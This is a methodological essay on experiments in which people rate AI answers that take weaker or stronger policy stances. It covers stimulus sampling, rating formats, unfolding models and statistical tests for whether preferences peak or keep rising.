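They suggest a simple way to notice the problem: describe the result by naming the individual items instead of their category. "Raters prefer moderate answers" seems like a general finding, but when it is written as "raters preferred text 9 to text 14", readers will wonder what else differed between the two texts.

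The statistical remedy is a model with *crossed random effects*, in which raters and texts are both samples from larger populations:

rating = rung average + rater's generosity + text's appeal + remaining noise

Rater and text effects are crossed because each rater reads several texts and several raters read each text. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), Judd, Westfall and Kenny explain that ignoring either source of variation leads researchers to report effects that disappear with new people or new materials. They had already called this a "pervasive but largely ignored problem" in the subtitle of *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the texts need not be a random sample of all possible texts, as long as the researcher could have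 chosen others.

With *k* texts and *n* ratings per rung, and a standard deviation of σ_t between texts on the same rung, the standard error of the difference between two rungs is

√( 2 × (σ_t² / k + σ² / n) )

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. If σ_t is 0.4, using one text per rung leaves a standard error of at least 0.4 × √2 = 0.57, however many raters there are. The table shows the effect of adding texts.

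| Texts per rung | Lowest possible standard error | Standard error with 515 ratings per rung | Chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 14% |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 36% |
| 36 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 62% |

Twelve texts per rung are much better than one, but detecting a difference of 0.3 with 80% power would take 28, even with unlimited raters. A researcher who ignores the variation between texts won't see that she needs more of them. With one text per rung and 515 raters, she will calculate a standard error of 0.09 and report a significant difference about 75% of the time even when the two rungs are equally popular.

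Matching the texts across rungs reduces the number of texts she needs. She can write one text for the closure, then make the +2 and +3 versions by changing only the recommendation and whatever depends on it. An unusually charming opening then appears on every rung, so its effect cancels out when she compares them. If the appeal of matched texts has a correlation of 0.75 across rungs, 36 texts per rung leave a standard error from texts of 0.05, instead of 0.09 for unmatched texts. The neutral answer will match less well because it has to give both sides.

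In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that researchers should choose materials to rule out rival explanations within the experiment, rather than to resemble all the materials they might have used. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, he and two colleagues propose sampling systematically from defined categories. For the answers about cars, the categories could be kinds of reasons, with one set of texts about safety, one about air quality and one about street life. Each set would cover every rung in favour. If ratings peak at the same rung in all three sets, a weak argument about safety can't explain the peak.

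### How many topics

Topics raise the same problem as texts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Almost all of that research used a single set of problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Experiments on voting have produced different results for military spending and abortion, so a study of AI answers that covers only local transport could mislead in the same way.

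Twelve topics with seven rungs and three texts per rung make 252 texts, far too many for one person to rate. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* recommends giving each participant only some of the materials, because long sessions tire people and make their answers less valid. *AffectCity* (2026), a study of how people respond to building facades, did this. Its 85 participants gave 1,275 ratings of 86 facades, about 15 per person and at least 12 per facade.

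### A complete assignment

The plan below uses those 252 texts and is designed to detect differences of 0.3 points between neighbouring rungs. With matched texts, each rung needs 690 ratings from raters at each position, instead of 515, to account for variation between texts. This brings the standard error to 0.09, which gives an 80% chance of detecting both the rise and the fall.

This applies to the average curve for these twelve topics. If the difference between two rungs varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.2, generalising to new topics raises the standard error to 0.11. The plan also provides too few ratings to measure a separate curve for each topic, with fewer than 60 per rung from raters at a given position.

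In the first session, people choose one of seven policies on each of the twelve topics. Those who choose a policy at ±1 or ±2 on at least five topics can continue. If 15% of people chose each of these four positions on each topic, and their views on different topics were unrelated, 94% would qualify. The real share is probably lower, because people with strong views on one topic often have them on others.

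In the second session, a few days later, each rater scores six single answers on six topics in random order, then a full ladder on a seventh. For the first four topics in the table, the computer picks those where the rater's position still has too few ratings, then draws the rung and the text at random. It repeats the position question before three of the six single answers. The plan needs 2,415 people to finish, so if a quarter drop out between sessions, about 3,400 have to start.

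| Topics per rater | Rater's position on the topic | Rungs | Ratings per rung | What the ratings test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, one answer each | −2 | −1, −2, −3 | 690 | Rise from −1 to −2, fall from −2 to −3 |
| | −1 | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 690 | Rise from 0 to −1, fall from −1 to −2 or −3 |
| | +1 | 0, +1, +2, +3 | 690 | Rise from 0 to +1, fall from +1 to +2 or +3 |
| | +2 | +1, +2, +3 | 690 | Rise from +1 to +2, fall from +2 to +3 |
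| 2, one answer each | Any except 0 | −1 or +1, whichever is on the other side | About 2,415 | Whether crossing to the other side costs more than distance alone |
| 1, at the end | ±1 or ±2 | All seven, in random order | 2,415 | Whether individual curves have the same shape as the average |

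## Choosing what raters are asked to report

The resident's score for an answer is hard to interpret without knowing what she was asked. If the researcher asks how much she agrees with the recommendation, the answer recommending the weekend closure should score highest. If the researcher asks whether the answer is fair to both sides, the neutral one probably will. Both curves would be accurate, but neither would show which answer she thinks is best.

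### Six questions about the same answer

The table shows what a researcher might expect from a neighbour at *v* = +2. The entries are guesses, not findings.

| Question | What her score mostly reflects | Likely best answer |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this answer overall? | Everything she values in an answer | Anywhere from 0 to +3 |
| Should the city do what it recommends? | Distance from her own view | +2 |
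| How far do you trust this AI? | Agreement and signs of bias | Between 0 and +2 |
| Is the answer fair to both sides? | How it treats each side's case | 0 |
| Which side does it favour, and how strongly? | The answer's position | None, since the score should rise along the whole ladder |
| Would you use this AI again? | What she wants an AI for | Depends on her purpose |

The agreement question needs careful wording. If asked "Do you agree with this answer?", a rater at +1 could give the permanent ban a high score because it is on her side. "Should the city do this?" focuses her on the policy itself. Neither version works for the neutral answer, which recommends nothing. The slant question measures what readers perceive rather than what they like, so it belongs among the manipulation checks. Whether someone would use the AI again depends on the task. A resident deciding how to vote in a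 local referendum may want both sides, but one writing to her councillor may want the best case for her own side.

Overall quality is the hardest question to interpret because each rater decides what to include. Suppose the neighbour gives weight *a* to agreement and weight *f* to fairness:

U = −a(v − c)² − f·c²

Setting the slope to zero puts her peak at

c\* = v × a / (a + f)

With *a* = 3 and *f* = 1, her score peaks at +1.5, and she gives the answers at +1 and +2 the same score, −4. If the instruction "judge quality, not agreement" lowers *a* to 1, her peak moves to +1 and the same two answers score −2 and −4, even though her opinion about cars and the texts haven't changed. Because *a*/(*a* + *f*) can't exceed 1, the answer she likes most under this mixture is never stronger than her own view.

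Raters may also be unable to follow such an instruction. The people who judged the strength of GPT-3's arguments still favoured their own side. Others may overcorrect and mark down answers they like to seem impartial. A researcher can give the instruction to a random half of the raters and see whether the peak moves. To predict the ratings that developers train on, she should copy the instructions those developers give their raters.

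Asking each rater all six questions requires fewer raters, but a rater's first reply may affect the rest. Someone who has just called an answer unfair, for example, may hesitate to call it excellent. It is safer to ask the main question first or to give each rater one question at random. Experiments with AI answers have found that ratings differ between such questions, so researchers can't use a curve for trust in place of one for quality.

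### Problems with numerical ratings

Many people choose the highest rating on a scale. When Seror (2026, *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*) asked 469 French respondents how much they agreed with two policy statements, 14% gave the first statement the maximum rating of 10, and 17% gave the second the same rating.

Such a *ceiling* can hide a peak. A rater who would like to score four answers 6, 7.5, 9 and 8 on a scale that ends at 7 has to record 6, 7, 7 and 7. The ceiling can't turn a rising curve into a falling one, because cutting off the high scores never puts a better answer below a worse one, but it does bend the curve. Scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 become 5, 6, 7 and 7, and Lewis and King's equation would then give a positive *bc* for a rater whose true curve is straight. Labelling the top of the scale "the best answer I can imagine" may leave more room, and a pilot can check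 whether it does.

The middle of the scale is ambiguous too. A 4 out of 7 may mean that the answer is mediocre, that the rater has no opinion, or that she has stopped reading. If a fifth of raters give every answer a 4, all differences in average rating between versions of the answer shrink by a fifth. A "can't say" button separates at least some of these raters from those who find the answer mediocre.

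People also use different parts of the scale. Suppose one resident uses only 3 to 5 and another uses everything from 1 to 7. The first gives the weekend closure 5 and the full ban 4, and the second gives them 3 and 6. The ban has the higher average, 5 to 4, though the two residents disagree and the second may feel no more strongly than the first. Fitting a separate constant for each rater corrects for some people scoring everything higher than others do, but not for some using a wider range. Dividing each person's scores by their spread corrects for the difference in range, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care.

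### Choices and rankings

Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids these problems because it involves no numbers. But a rater who finds both answers equally good still has to pick one, and seeing them side by side encourages the rater to focus on their differences. Seven answers also make 21 pairs, so at 160 words per answer, a rater who read both texts in every pair would read 6,720 words on one question about cars.

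Ranking all seven answers takes less reading than comparing every pair, but more memory. Barokas, Choen and Darioshi compared the two formats in an experiment with 366 people and sets of ten options. Individual error rates were about 30% lower when people made every pairwise choice than when they ranked the whole set, but ten options require 45 choices. For long texts, ranking three answers or comparing a few critical pairs seems more practical than either format.

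A study can collect more than one kind of response, such as choices and ratings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzes both, from 14,239 respondents who each evaluated nine pairs of proposed AI rules. If the two formats disagree, the cause may be noise rather than a difference in preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices with stated valuations from the same people across 84 groupings of data. When the model included noise, the two did not differ in a systematic direction. That result concerns economic preferences and assumes that tastes and noise are normally distributed, but it is a reason to model the noise in each format before explaining a gap between them.

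### The six orders of three answers

Suppose a rater ranks the weekend closure (+1), the daily ban with exemptions (+2) and the permanent ban (+3). The last column of the table shows where her peak must be if she likes answers less the further they are from it, equally in both directions.

| Order, best first | Shape | Position of her peak |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +2, +3 | Monotone, falling | Below +1.5 |
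| +2, +1, +3 | Middle answer first | Between +1.5 and +2 |
| +2, +3, +1 | Middle answer first | Between +2 and +2.5 |
| +3, +2, +1 | Monotone, rising | Above +2.5 |
| +1, +3, +2 | Middle answer last | None possible |
| +3, +1, +2 | Middle answer last | None possible |

No single-peaked or monotone rater would put the middle answer, +2, last, so the final two rows measure error. Someone who answers at random produces each order a sixth of the time, and so puts the middle answer first a third of the time. If 33% of raters in a study rank +2 first, that is therefore no evidence of a peak.

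The same arithmetic can be used to correct for random answering. Suppose 54% of raters put the middle answer first, 36% give a monotone order and 10% put the middle answer last. If everyone who put the middle answer last was answering at random, random raters make up 30% of the sample and also add 10 points to each of the other two groups. Among the remaining 70%, the share who put the middle answer first is (54 − 10)/70, or 63%.

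Random answering should split the middle-last group evenly between its two orders. If nearly all of them choose +3, +1, +2, random answering doesn't explain the result. The text at +2 may be badly written, or raters who want a full ban may see the version with exemptions as a feeble compromise. Careful raters who accidentally swap two neighbouring places produce a different pattern. A rater whose true order is +3, +2, +1 creates a false peak if she swaps the first two places and a valley if she swaps the last two. A rater whose true order starts with +2 can't create a valley with one such swap.

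The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the idea behind the table's last column in 1950 and called it *unfolding*. If the ladder were a strip of paper with a mark for each answer, folding it at the rater's favourite position would put the marks in order of their distance from the fold, which is the order in which she ranks the answers. The researcher sees only this order and has to work out where the fold is.

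Rankings of four answers can also reveal something about how the answers are spaced. Suppose many raters choose the order +2, +1, 0, +3. They prefer +2 to +1, so their peaks lie above the midpoint between +1 and +2. They also prefer 0 to +3, so their peaks lie below the midpoint between 0 and +3. Both can be true only if the step from +2 to +3 is larger than the step from 0 to +1. If hardly anyone gives the order +1, +2, +3, 0, which would imply the reverse, the permanent ban is further out than its label suggests.

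This reasoning assumes that raters equally dislike answers that go too far and answers that don't go far enough. If they dislike the first kind more, they could give the same rankings even if the ladder were evenly spaced.

### Testing for a peak with tailored pairs

People don't seem to weigh opposite changes to their ideal public budget equally. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues asked members of an Israeli internet panel to divide a budget of 100 among several areas, usually three. Participants then chose between pairs of other budgets built around their stated ideal. In one poll, someone who weighed both directions equally would have found adding a set of changes to the ideal exactly as bad as subtracting it. Only 3 of 61 people chose consistently with that symmetry in all six groups of comparisons.

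Their test of single-peakedness did not assume symmetric preferences. In each of ten pairs, one budget was at least as close to the person's ideal in every area and closer in at least one, so anyone with single-peaked preferences should choose it, whatever formula she uses. Of 87 people, 66 (76%) always did, and 79 (91%) did so in at least nine pairs. Someone choosing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. The errors looked more like lapses of attention than difficulty choosing between similar budgets, because excluding choices between similar budgets made only three more people fully consistent.

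The result is weaker than it looks, because Amster and colleagues had already removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks. Each check paired the person's own stated ideal budget with another budget, and she had to choose her ideal to pass. The checks removed 48% or 37% of all observations across the polls, depending on whether the total in the abstract or the one in the main text is right. Many of those people were surely careless, but in a study of AI answers the same check would also remove every rater at +1 who prefers the answer at +3, which would guarantee a result against the directional rule. A safer check repeats a pair with the order reversed.

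The pairs themselves also work well here. For a resident at +1, each pair has two answers on the same side of her position, such as +2 and +3, or 0 and −1. If her curve peaks at her own view, she chooses the nearer answer each time, even if she minds an answer going too far twice as much as one not going far enough. If she chooses +3 over +2, that is evidence against a peak at her own view, though her curve may still peak further out.

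### Putting a price on answers

Seror tests for a peak by making people compromise. Respondents to a June 2024 survey rated how far policies should support disadvantaged groups and how far they should support groups that contribute to the economy. They first answered freely from 0 to 10. In 19 further rounds, each answer had a price and the total cost had to equal a fixed budget, so moving one slider also moved the other.

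Suppose a person's ideal answers to two questions are 7 and 5. One round requires her answers to add up to 8, and she chooses 5 and 3. If her preferences are single-peaked, her ideal must be higher on both questions or lower on both. Another round requires the first answer to exceed the second by 6, and she chooses 9 and 3. Her ideal must then be lower on the first question and higher on the second, or the reverse. Apart from borderline cases, the two rounds place her ideal between 5 and 9 on the first question and at 3 or above on the second. More rounds narrow the area further, and no step depends on what she means by a 7 when she answers freely.

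For the median respondent, the best-fitting ideal points covered less than 1% of the possible answers. On average, a single ideal point could account for 82% of a person's rounds. That share is fairly high, but the method maximizes it by choosing which rounds to drop. Simulated random choices never reached 100%, but that doesn't show how close they would come to 82%. The test also checks only a necessary condition for single-peakedness, so passing it doesn't prove that the whole curve has one peak.

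A researcher could ask raters to choose between combinations of answers from two ladders, since raters can't adjust a written answer with a slider. One hypothetical system might give the +3 answer on cars and the neutral answer on the four-day week, while another gives the +1 answer on cars and the +2 answer on the four-day week. The choice would show how much strength on one topic a rater gives up to get more on the other.

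### Direction and intensity in forced choices

Many survey experiments ask people to choose between two options that differ in several attributes at once, a design called a *conjoint experiment*. Researchers usually report the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes, the competing options and the respondents.

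Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that this average can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces an example from their work with four candidates, a man and a woman from each US party. Three voters rank both Republicans above both Democrats and prefer the man within each party. Two voters rank both women above both men and prefer the Democrat within each sex. So three of the five voters prefer the man when both candidates are from the same party. But across the six possible contests, men get 14 votes and women get 16. Each sex has 30 chances to win a vote, so the AMCE of being male is (14 − 16)/30, or −1/15.

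The minority prevails because it cares more about a candidate's sex than party, while the majority cares more about party. If we substitute mild answers for men, strong answers for women and long answers for Republicans, the same votes suggest that raters want strong answers, even though three of the five prefer a mild answer to a strong one of the same length.

Defenders of the AMCE reply that it measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's share of the vote, which is often what election researchers want to know. A preference that never decides anyone's vote matters little in a real election, however many people hold it. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful. He also warns against weighting every combination of attributes equally without a reason, because the average depends on which combinations people see.

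A stance experiment can avoid much of the problem by pairing answers that differ only in strength. The share choosing each answer is then the share of people who prefer it, apart from errors and forced picks between answers they like equally. If other features have to vary, Abramson and colleagues show how to calculate upper and lower limits on the share of respondents who prefer a given feature. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* estimates the effects of features for each respondent separately, though it recommends some changes to the task.

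Even a clean count of choices doesn't show how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters at +1 like the weekend closure half a point more than the full ban, and the other 40 like the ban two points more. More raters would choose the closure, by 60 to 40, but the ban would have the higher average rating, by (40 × 2 − 60 × 0.5)/100 = 0.5 points. A study that collects only choices would miss how strongly the 40 prefer the ban, and reporting only average ratings would hide the fact that they are a minority.

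## Estimating whether ratings peak or keep rising

The researcher should plot the ratings before fitting any equation. The most useful plot has the answer's position on the horizontal axis, the mean rating on the vertical axis, and a separate line for each group of raters who share a position. If raters at +1 and +2 prefer the answer closest to their own position, their lines peak at +1 and +2 respectively. If they reward strength, both lines rise all the way to the positive end of the scale, and the +2 line rises faster. If they prefer neutrality, both lines peak at 0.

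### What happens when the groups are pooled

Suppose half of the raters stand at −2 and half at +2, and all of them follow the proximity rule, −(v − c)².

| Raters | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −16 | −25 |
| At +2 | −25 | −16 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −13 | −8 | −5 | −4 | −5 | −8 | −13 |

The average is −4 at the neutral answer and −8 at either +2 or −2, so the pooled curve peaks at the neutral answer, although no individual rater's curve does. A researcher who saw only the averages in the bottom row would report that people want answers that take no side.

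For any group of proximity raters whose positions have mean *m* and variance *s²*, the average score is

−(c − m)² − s²

This is the curve of a single rater at the group's average position, *m*, lowered by the same amount at every rung. Under the directional rule, the average rating is *m* × *c*. If half the raters are on each side, *m* is 0 and the line is flat, as it would be if no rater had a preference. If 60% are at +2 and 40% at −2, *m* is 0.4, and the sample appears to mildly favor restrictions on cars.

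Splitting the sample into groups leaves fewer ratings for each line. The researcher can recover some by *folding* the scale, which means reversing the signs of both *v* and *c* for everyone on the minus side. A rater at −1 who scores the answer at −3 then counts as a rater at +1 who scores it at +3. She should look at the unfolded lines first, because folding would hide the difference if one side's answers were better written.

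### Reading the peak from the general equation

Lewis and King's equation turns the plot into two numbers. With a separate constant *a* for each rater, it becomes

rating = a + 2·b2·v·c − bc·c²

and the peak is at (b2/bc) × v. The equation assumes that a rater at 0 likes the neutral answer best. If the answers in favour of restrictions happen to be more appealing, everybody's peak moves toward them, and adding a term b1·c before folding allows for this. The peak is then at (b1/2 + b2·v)/bc.

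Many statistical programs treat the raters' constants as random draws, which assumes that generous raters are equally common at every position. Lewis and King tested a similar assumption on their Norwegian voters and rejected it. The assumption is even riskier in a study that chooses the rungs to suit each rater's position, because generous raters' high ratings could then look like a preference for those rungs. Fitting a separate constant for each rater, or at least for each position on each topic, avoids the problem.

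### Why a significant squared term does not prove a peak

A negative squared term in a fitted curve shows only that the curve bends downward, which is also true when ratings rise steeply and then level off. Researchers often report a peak because the term is negative and significant, but that result alone doesn't establish one.

Suppose raters at +2 dislike getting no recommendation but otherwise prefer stronger answers. The table shows their mean ratings and the best-fitting quadratic curve.

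| | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| Fitted curve | 3.08 | 4.76 | 5.54 | 5.42 |

The ratings rise at every step, but the fitted quadratic curve peaks at +2.37 and then falls because the neutral answer, at 0, scored low. A quadratic fitted to a steep rise followed by a slower one must eventually turn down. Without the neutral answer, the curve through the other three means peaks at +4.5, beyond the end of the ladder.

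Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this fault in a published study of AI use and creativity. Workers rated how much they used AI on a seven-point scale, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The study reported that creativity peaked at a moderate level of AI use, 4.5. But 38% of the workers scored below 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% scored 6 or higher. When Simonsohn dropped the workers below 2, the peak disappeared, even though he kept all the data from the upper end.

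Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, gives a general reason to distrust such curves. Ordinary regression minimizes the total squared error, so it fits best where there are many observations and may fit badly elsewhere. An experimenter, unlike an observer of real workers, can collect the same number of ratings on every rung. That helps but isn't enough, because the false peak in the table arises even with equal numbers.

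### Lind and Mehlum's test of both slopes

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. They observed that a peak inside a range requires the curve to rise at the low end and fall at the high end, so a researcher has to establish both. For a fitted curve

rating = a + β·c + γ·c²

the slope at any point is β + 2γc. On rungs from 0 to +3, the researcher calculates the slope at 0, which is β, and the slope at +3, which is β + 6γ. She then runs a one-sided test on each, and claims a peak only if the first slope is significantly above zero and the second significantly below it. The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two. She needs no correction for running two tests, because both have to succeed.

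An easier way to picture the same test is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the position of the peak and check whether all of it lies inside the ladder. Because the peak's position is a ratio of two estimates, Lind and Mehlum recommend Fieller's method, which gives an exact interval for such ratios. The usual approximation can be badly off in small samples.

Lind and Mehlum illustrated the test with data from 29 countries on whether inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. The squared term had a t-value of 2.89, but the downward slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The test still supported a peak, but much more weakly than the squared term suggested. They also read seven articles in the *American Economic Review* that claimed to find such curves. They wrote that hardly any work in the field used an adequate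 formal test, though they thought most of the claims were fairly safe.

The test's weakness is that it takes both slopes from the fitted quadratic. In the table of ratings that rise and level off, the fitted slope at +3 is −0.57. If each mean has a standard error of 0.05, the slope's standard error is 0.08, and the test finds a statistically significant fall that is not in the data. Simonsohn (2017) objects in *Two-lines* that the test is valid only if the true curve is quadratic, which researchers cannot verify.

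### Simonsohn's two lines

Simonsohn's own test replaces the curve with two straight lines. The *twolines* software follows these steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve that has no set shape.
2. Find its highest point away from the ends.
3. Starting from there, choose a *breakpoint* that gives more of the data to the line with the weaker evidence. Simonsohn calls this the "Robin Hood" procedure.
4. Fit one straight line below the breakpoint and another above it, without making them meet.
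5. Claim a peak only if the first line rises, the second falls, and each slope is significant.

The two-lines test works even if ratings don't follow straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope over its part of the range. For the same reason, the lines shouldn't be forced to meet, since a steep rise on one side can then tilt the line on the other. In the study of AI use and creativity, the test gave p = .81, so there was no real support for a peak. In the table of levelling ratings, both lines rise wherever the researcher puts the breakpoint.

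Yair Heller found a case in which the two-lines test reported false peaks about 20% of the time, because the ratings were noisier on one side of the breakpoint than on the other. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow the noise to vary. Gelman (2017), in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)*, welcomed the exchange but said he did not accept the hypothesis-testing framework that both men used. In a comment on his post, Dean Eckles pointed out that Simonsohn supported the test with simulations and informal arguments but no proof. These criticisms are not a reason to return to the quadratic test, which did far worse in the same simulations.

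A more practical problem for rating studies is that the procedure treats every rating as independent. *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences in a Large, International Sample* used the procedure to find that the importance women attached to a partner's wish to be a parent rose until about age 30 and then fell. According to the paper, the researchers could not combine the test with a multilevel model, so they could not account for differences between countries. Experimenters who collect several ratings per person and several per text would have the same problem, and their standard errors would be too small.

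### Comparing rungs directly

A ladder has only a few rungs, so the researcher can apply the logic of both tests without fitting a curve or line. To show that raters at +1 have a peak, she picks a middle rung and tests whether its mean rating is higher than the means for one rung below it and one rung above it. She takes the standard errors from a model with random effects for raters and texts.

The choice of rungs affects the test's power to detect a peak. Kostyshak warns that comparing each group with its neighbour needs a large sample near the turning point, because the curve is nearly flat there. For a proximity rater at +1, the answer at +2 scores 1 point lower than the one at +1, and the answer at +3 scores 4 points lower. Comparing +1 with 0 and +3 is therefore a better test for a peak than comparing it with 0 and +2, though it doesn't locate the peak as closely.

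She also has to avoid choosing the middle rung from the same ratings she uses to test it. Suppose ratings rise from 0 to +1 and are then truly flat. If she picks whichever of +1 and +2 scored higher and tests it against +3 at the 5% level, she will wrongly find a fall nearly 9% of the time. She can instead name the rung in advance, or use half of the raters to choose it and the other half to test it. In a notebook on this problem, Quent (2021) considers testing a range of breakpoints and correcting for the number of tests. He also found in simulations that when the data have no real bend, the turning point of a smooth curve often lands at the very end of the range.

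Other methods don't assume a particular curve. Kostyshak measures how much smoothing a curve needs before it has only one turn, and rejects the single-turn shape if it needs too much. But a curve that never turns also passes, so the test can't distinguish a peak from a steady rise. *A Unifying Framework for Testing Shape Restrictions* (2021) includes a test that suits this purpose better because it starts by assuming the curve is monotone. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019), which mentions single-peaked preferences as an example, covers both kinds of shape. These methods are most useful when positions vary continuously, for instance when the researcher replaces the seven labels with the judges' medians for 252 texts.

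### Errors in the rater's position

Some people recorded at +2 actually hold a different position, and may have clicked carelessly or misread a policy. Suppose that of 100 proximity raters recorded at +2, 60 are truly at +2, 30 at +1 and 10 at 0. Their average position is +1.5, so by the formula for pooled groups their average curve peaks there. As a group they seem to prefer an answer milder than their recorded view, even though each of them likes the answer closest to their true view best.

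In the general equation, the error affects only one of the two coefficients. Let λ (lambda) be the share of the variation in recorded positions that reflects true differences:

λ = variance of true positions / variance of recorded positions

If the sample is centred on 0 and the errors are unrelated to the true positions, a group of raters recorded at position *v* has a true average position of about λ × *v*. The estimate of *b2* therefore shrinks to λ × *b2*. The estimate of *bc* doesn't change, because the c² term doesn't contain the rater's position. With λ = 0.8, proximity raters have an apparent ratio of 0.8 instead of 1. A researcher might conclude that these raters give fairness a quarter of the weight they give agreement, because that weighting would also produce a ratio of 0.8.

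Directional raters are safer from this error. A mistake in *v* makes their line less steep but keeps it straight, so it can't create a peak.

The researcher corrects the ratio by dividing it by λ. To estimate λ, she can ask people for their positions twice and fit a straight line that predicts the second report from the first. The slope of the line is her estimate. It will be too low if people change their minds between sessions, and too high if they misunderstand a policy the same way both times. Small differences in λ matter because an apparent ratio of 0.8 becomes 0.89 if λ is 0.9 and 1.14 if λ is 0.7, so the same data could indicate a preference for milder answers or for stronger ones.

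Errors in the answer's position can also matter. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that giving each candidate one average position, when voters disagree about where the candidate stands, makes proximity voting look rarer than it is. This is a smaller problem in an experiment with written answers. If readers' perceptions scatter evenly around the judges' median, and equally widely on every rung, the scatter lowers a proximity rater's average score by the same amount on each rung and does not move the peak.

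### Raters with different peaks

So far, everybody with the same position has had the same curve. A more flexible model gives each rater her own peak, *p*:

rating = a − b·(c − p)², with p = k·v + u

Here *k* corresponds to the ratio b2/bc, and *u* is how far this rater's peak lies from the one her position predicts. Four or five ratings are too few to locate one person's peak precisely, so the model estimates all the peaks together and pulls uncertain ones toward the general pattern.

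A simpler approach fits a separate curve to each person's data and then studies the coefficients. *Acoustic and Attentional Challenges Shape the Balance Between Attended and Competing Speech* (2026) does this in an experiment on how listeners follow one speaker while another competes for attention. It counts a curve as an inverted U only if the coefficients on the squared term are significantly negative across participants, the fitted peak lies between 0.1 and 0.9 on the scale, and both ends are sufficiently far below the peak. The last two conditions would be worth copying. Its rule for the remaining curves is weaker, because it treats as flat any curve without a significant result, and a small study would have many such curves.

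Neither method suits a sample that contains two kinds of people. The next table shows three rules for raters at +1, with each score given relative to the rater's score for the neutral answer.

| Rule | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, −0.4(v − c)² | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Strength, 0.8vc | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Mixed, 0.8vc − 0.2c² | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The third row is exactly the average of the other two for raters at any position. So if half the raters in a sample favor closeness and half favor strength, the sample has the same mean ratings as one in which everyone wants an answer twice as far out as their own view, and the two can't be distinguished with any amount of data on group means.

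A *mixture model* uses the individual ratings instead. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few types, each with its own curve, and estimates the curves and the size of each type together. The program starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, and re-estimates the curves using those probabilities as weights. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

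For example, suppose a rater at +1 scores the answers at 0, +1, +2 and +3 as 4, 5, 6 and 5. If the three types are equally common and each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 56% that she follows the mixed rule, 30% that she rewards strength and just under 15% that she rewards closeness. A single ladder is weak evidence of a rater's type, but we can estimate how common each type is from the ladders of 2,000 raters.

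Mixture models will also divide a sample into types when people vary by degrees. The researcher should hold out some ratings and check whether the types predict them better than a model in which the peak varies continuously across people. Including a type that answers at random also helps, because careless raters would otherwise be assigned to one of the other types.

### Unfolding models for ratings

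All these equations treat the step from 3 to 4 on the rating scale as equal to the step from 6 to 7. *Unfolding models for graded responses* drop this assumption by extending Coombs's idea from rankings to ratings. In the *generalized graded unfolding model*, which the psychometrician James Roberts and colleagues published in 2000, a rater can give an answer a 3 for either of two reasons, because it doesn't go far enough for her or because it goes too far. The model calculates the two probabilities and adds them:

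P(rating of 3) = P(3, answer too weak) + P(3, answer too strong)

The probability of a high rating is therefore greatest when the answer is at the rater's ideal position, and it falls as the answer moves away in either direction. The usual alternative, a *graded response model*, allows only one reason for a low score, so its predicted ratings keep rising with position. Both models treat a rating of 7 as covering everything above some threshold, which reduces the false bend that the rating scale's ceiling creates in the quadratic curve.

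Comparing how well the two models fit can mislead, because an unfolding model can also fit a rising curve by placing the rater's ideal beyond the last answer. If the model also estimates the answers' positions from the ratings, it may stretch the scale to allow this. Fixing the answers at the judges' medians prevents the stretching. The researcher can then check where the model places the ideals of raters at +1. If most of them are past +3, the unfolding model predicts that those raters' ratings rise over the whole ladder, as the directional rule does.

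### One data set from start to finish

An invented data set shows how the steps work together. Half of the raters follow the closeness rule in the last table and the other half follow the strength rule, and the recorded positions have λ = 0.8. The researcher, who knows neither fact, folds the scale and gets these means, which contain small random errors. Each mean has a standard error of 0.05, which includes the variation between texts.

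| Recorded position | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4.42 | 4.80 | 4.91 | 4.50 |
| +2 | 3.98 | 5.12 | 5.73 | 6.05 |

In the plot, the first line rises and then falls, while the second keeps rising. If she had averaged both sides of the question without folding, the 2vc terms would have cancelled, leaving a curve of about −0.2c² that peaks at the neutral answer.

Fitting the general equation to all eight means gives *b2* = 0.32 and *bc* = 0.20. The ratio *b2*/*bc* is 1.59 before rounding, which puts the peaks at +1.6 for the first group and +3.2 for the second.

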